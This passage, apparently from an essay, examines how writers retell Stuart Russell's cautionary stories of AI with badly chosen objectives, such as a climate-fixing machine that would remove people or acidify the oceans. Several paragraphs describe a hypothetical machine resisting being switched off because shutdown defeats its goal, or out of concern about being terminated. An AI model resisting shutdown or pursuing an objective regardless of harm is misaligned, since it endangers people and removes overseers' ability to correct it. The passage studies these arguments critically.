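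The ocean machine would face the same problem. It has to allow for the possibility that people care about oxygen, without treating their wishes to breathe on Tuesday and on Wednesday as separate questions. Alexander reports that Russell admits no working system can yet learn this way, but thinks current ideas about machine learning cover it in principle.

### Whether the two stories merge

None of the ten writers combines the ocean and carbon dioxide stories. Wells describes the machine's job more broadly than Russell did, as solving climate change, but the rest of her version is about carbon dioxide. One likely reason the writers don't combine the stories is that Russell told the ocean story in the book and the carbon dioxide story in the newspaper article and the radio interview, so a writer working from a single source would find only one of them.

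Russell has come closer to combining the climate and ocean examples than the people who retell them. On the Aventine podcast, he imagined a machine that turns the oceans into sulphuric acid while fixing the climate. This machine has the goal from the climate example, but it damages the oceans, which the machine in the other example was meant to repair.

Combining the stories would matter if readers lost track of how each machine harms people. Changing the chemistry might save people from the ocean machine, but it wouldn't save them from a machine whose plan is to remove them.

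A short guide printed with Fortson's interview makes almost the opposite change. According to the guide, a future general AI could fix problems like climate change and could also exterminate humanity. In Russell's stories, one machine does both with the same plan, but the guide's wording makes the benefit and the danger sound like separate abilities, perhaps belonging to a good machine and a bad one.

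### How indifference becomes hostility

Most writers who discuss the machine's motives accurately report that it has no ill will. Hostility is more likely to appear in headlines and pictures. The BBC's headline calls AI "an enemy of the human race", leaving out Russell's qualifier "in effect". The two sentences below it correct this by explaining that the danger is a machine "too competent" at pursuing objectives that people haven't thought through.

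Russell has tried to prevent this. Dihal repeats a story from Russell's book about a World Economic Forum meeting, where he guessed, off the record, that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph published his remarks with pictures of "rampaging Terminator robots". By the time Fortson interviewed him, Russell was refusing to speak to journalists unless they promised not to use a picture of a Terminator. A variable missing from an objective is much harder to illustrate than a killer robot.

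Fortson finds the Terminator rule slightly ironic because Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down student protesters. People in the film build the drones to kill, so the harm is intended. Fortson, Prospect's writer and The Day's writer each discuss such weapons in the same article as machines with badly chosen goals. A hurried reader could easily combine the two and picture a climate machine that somebody designed to attack people.

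Alexander, though a careful writer, slips when he explains why people couldn't just switch a dangerous AI off. He writes that a "truly malicious" one would hide its malice, but in his own account the paperclip machine resists without any malice, because fewer paperclips would exist if people switched it off.

The clearest reversal is in Koch's opinion column in *Germansplaining*, where a photo caption says Russell warns that AI "has ambitions of its own". Russell wrote in the New York Times that machines, unlike humans, "have no objectives of their own". Koch may not have written the caption, and it may refer to something Russell has said since about newer systems.

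Russell's own emphasis has changed in at least one recent interview. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, from December 2025, a machine might use the atmosphere as a weapon by sucking the heat out of it. Its possible motive is concern that people might "terminate it", rather than a goal of repairing the climate. This motive still doesn't require hatred, since a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. But without a goal that people gave it, the machine looks much more like the enemy in a film. Russell says he is working on systems that are "happy to be turned off", which describes the result of his remedy but omits the uncertainty that produces it.

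Druzin and colleagues replace indifference with misunderstanding. They say the paperclip machine has "no trace of malign intent", but they explain such disasters partly by a "lack of proper understanding of context". They compare the machine to Amelia Bedelia, a housekeeper in children's books who is told to put the lights out and leaves the light bulbs on the doorstep. Amelia wants to please her employers and would bring the bulbs back in if they explained what they meant, whereas Russell's climate machine could understand the explanation perfectly and carry on.

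The comparison makes the problem seem easier than Russell thinks, because it suggests that a machine with a better grasp of English would be safe. But Druzin and colleagues could have found some support for the comparison in a passage they quote from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Russell and Norvig warn there that people must be careful what they ask a machine for, whereas a human "would have no trouble realizing" that nobody meant the request literally.
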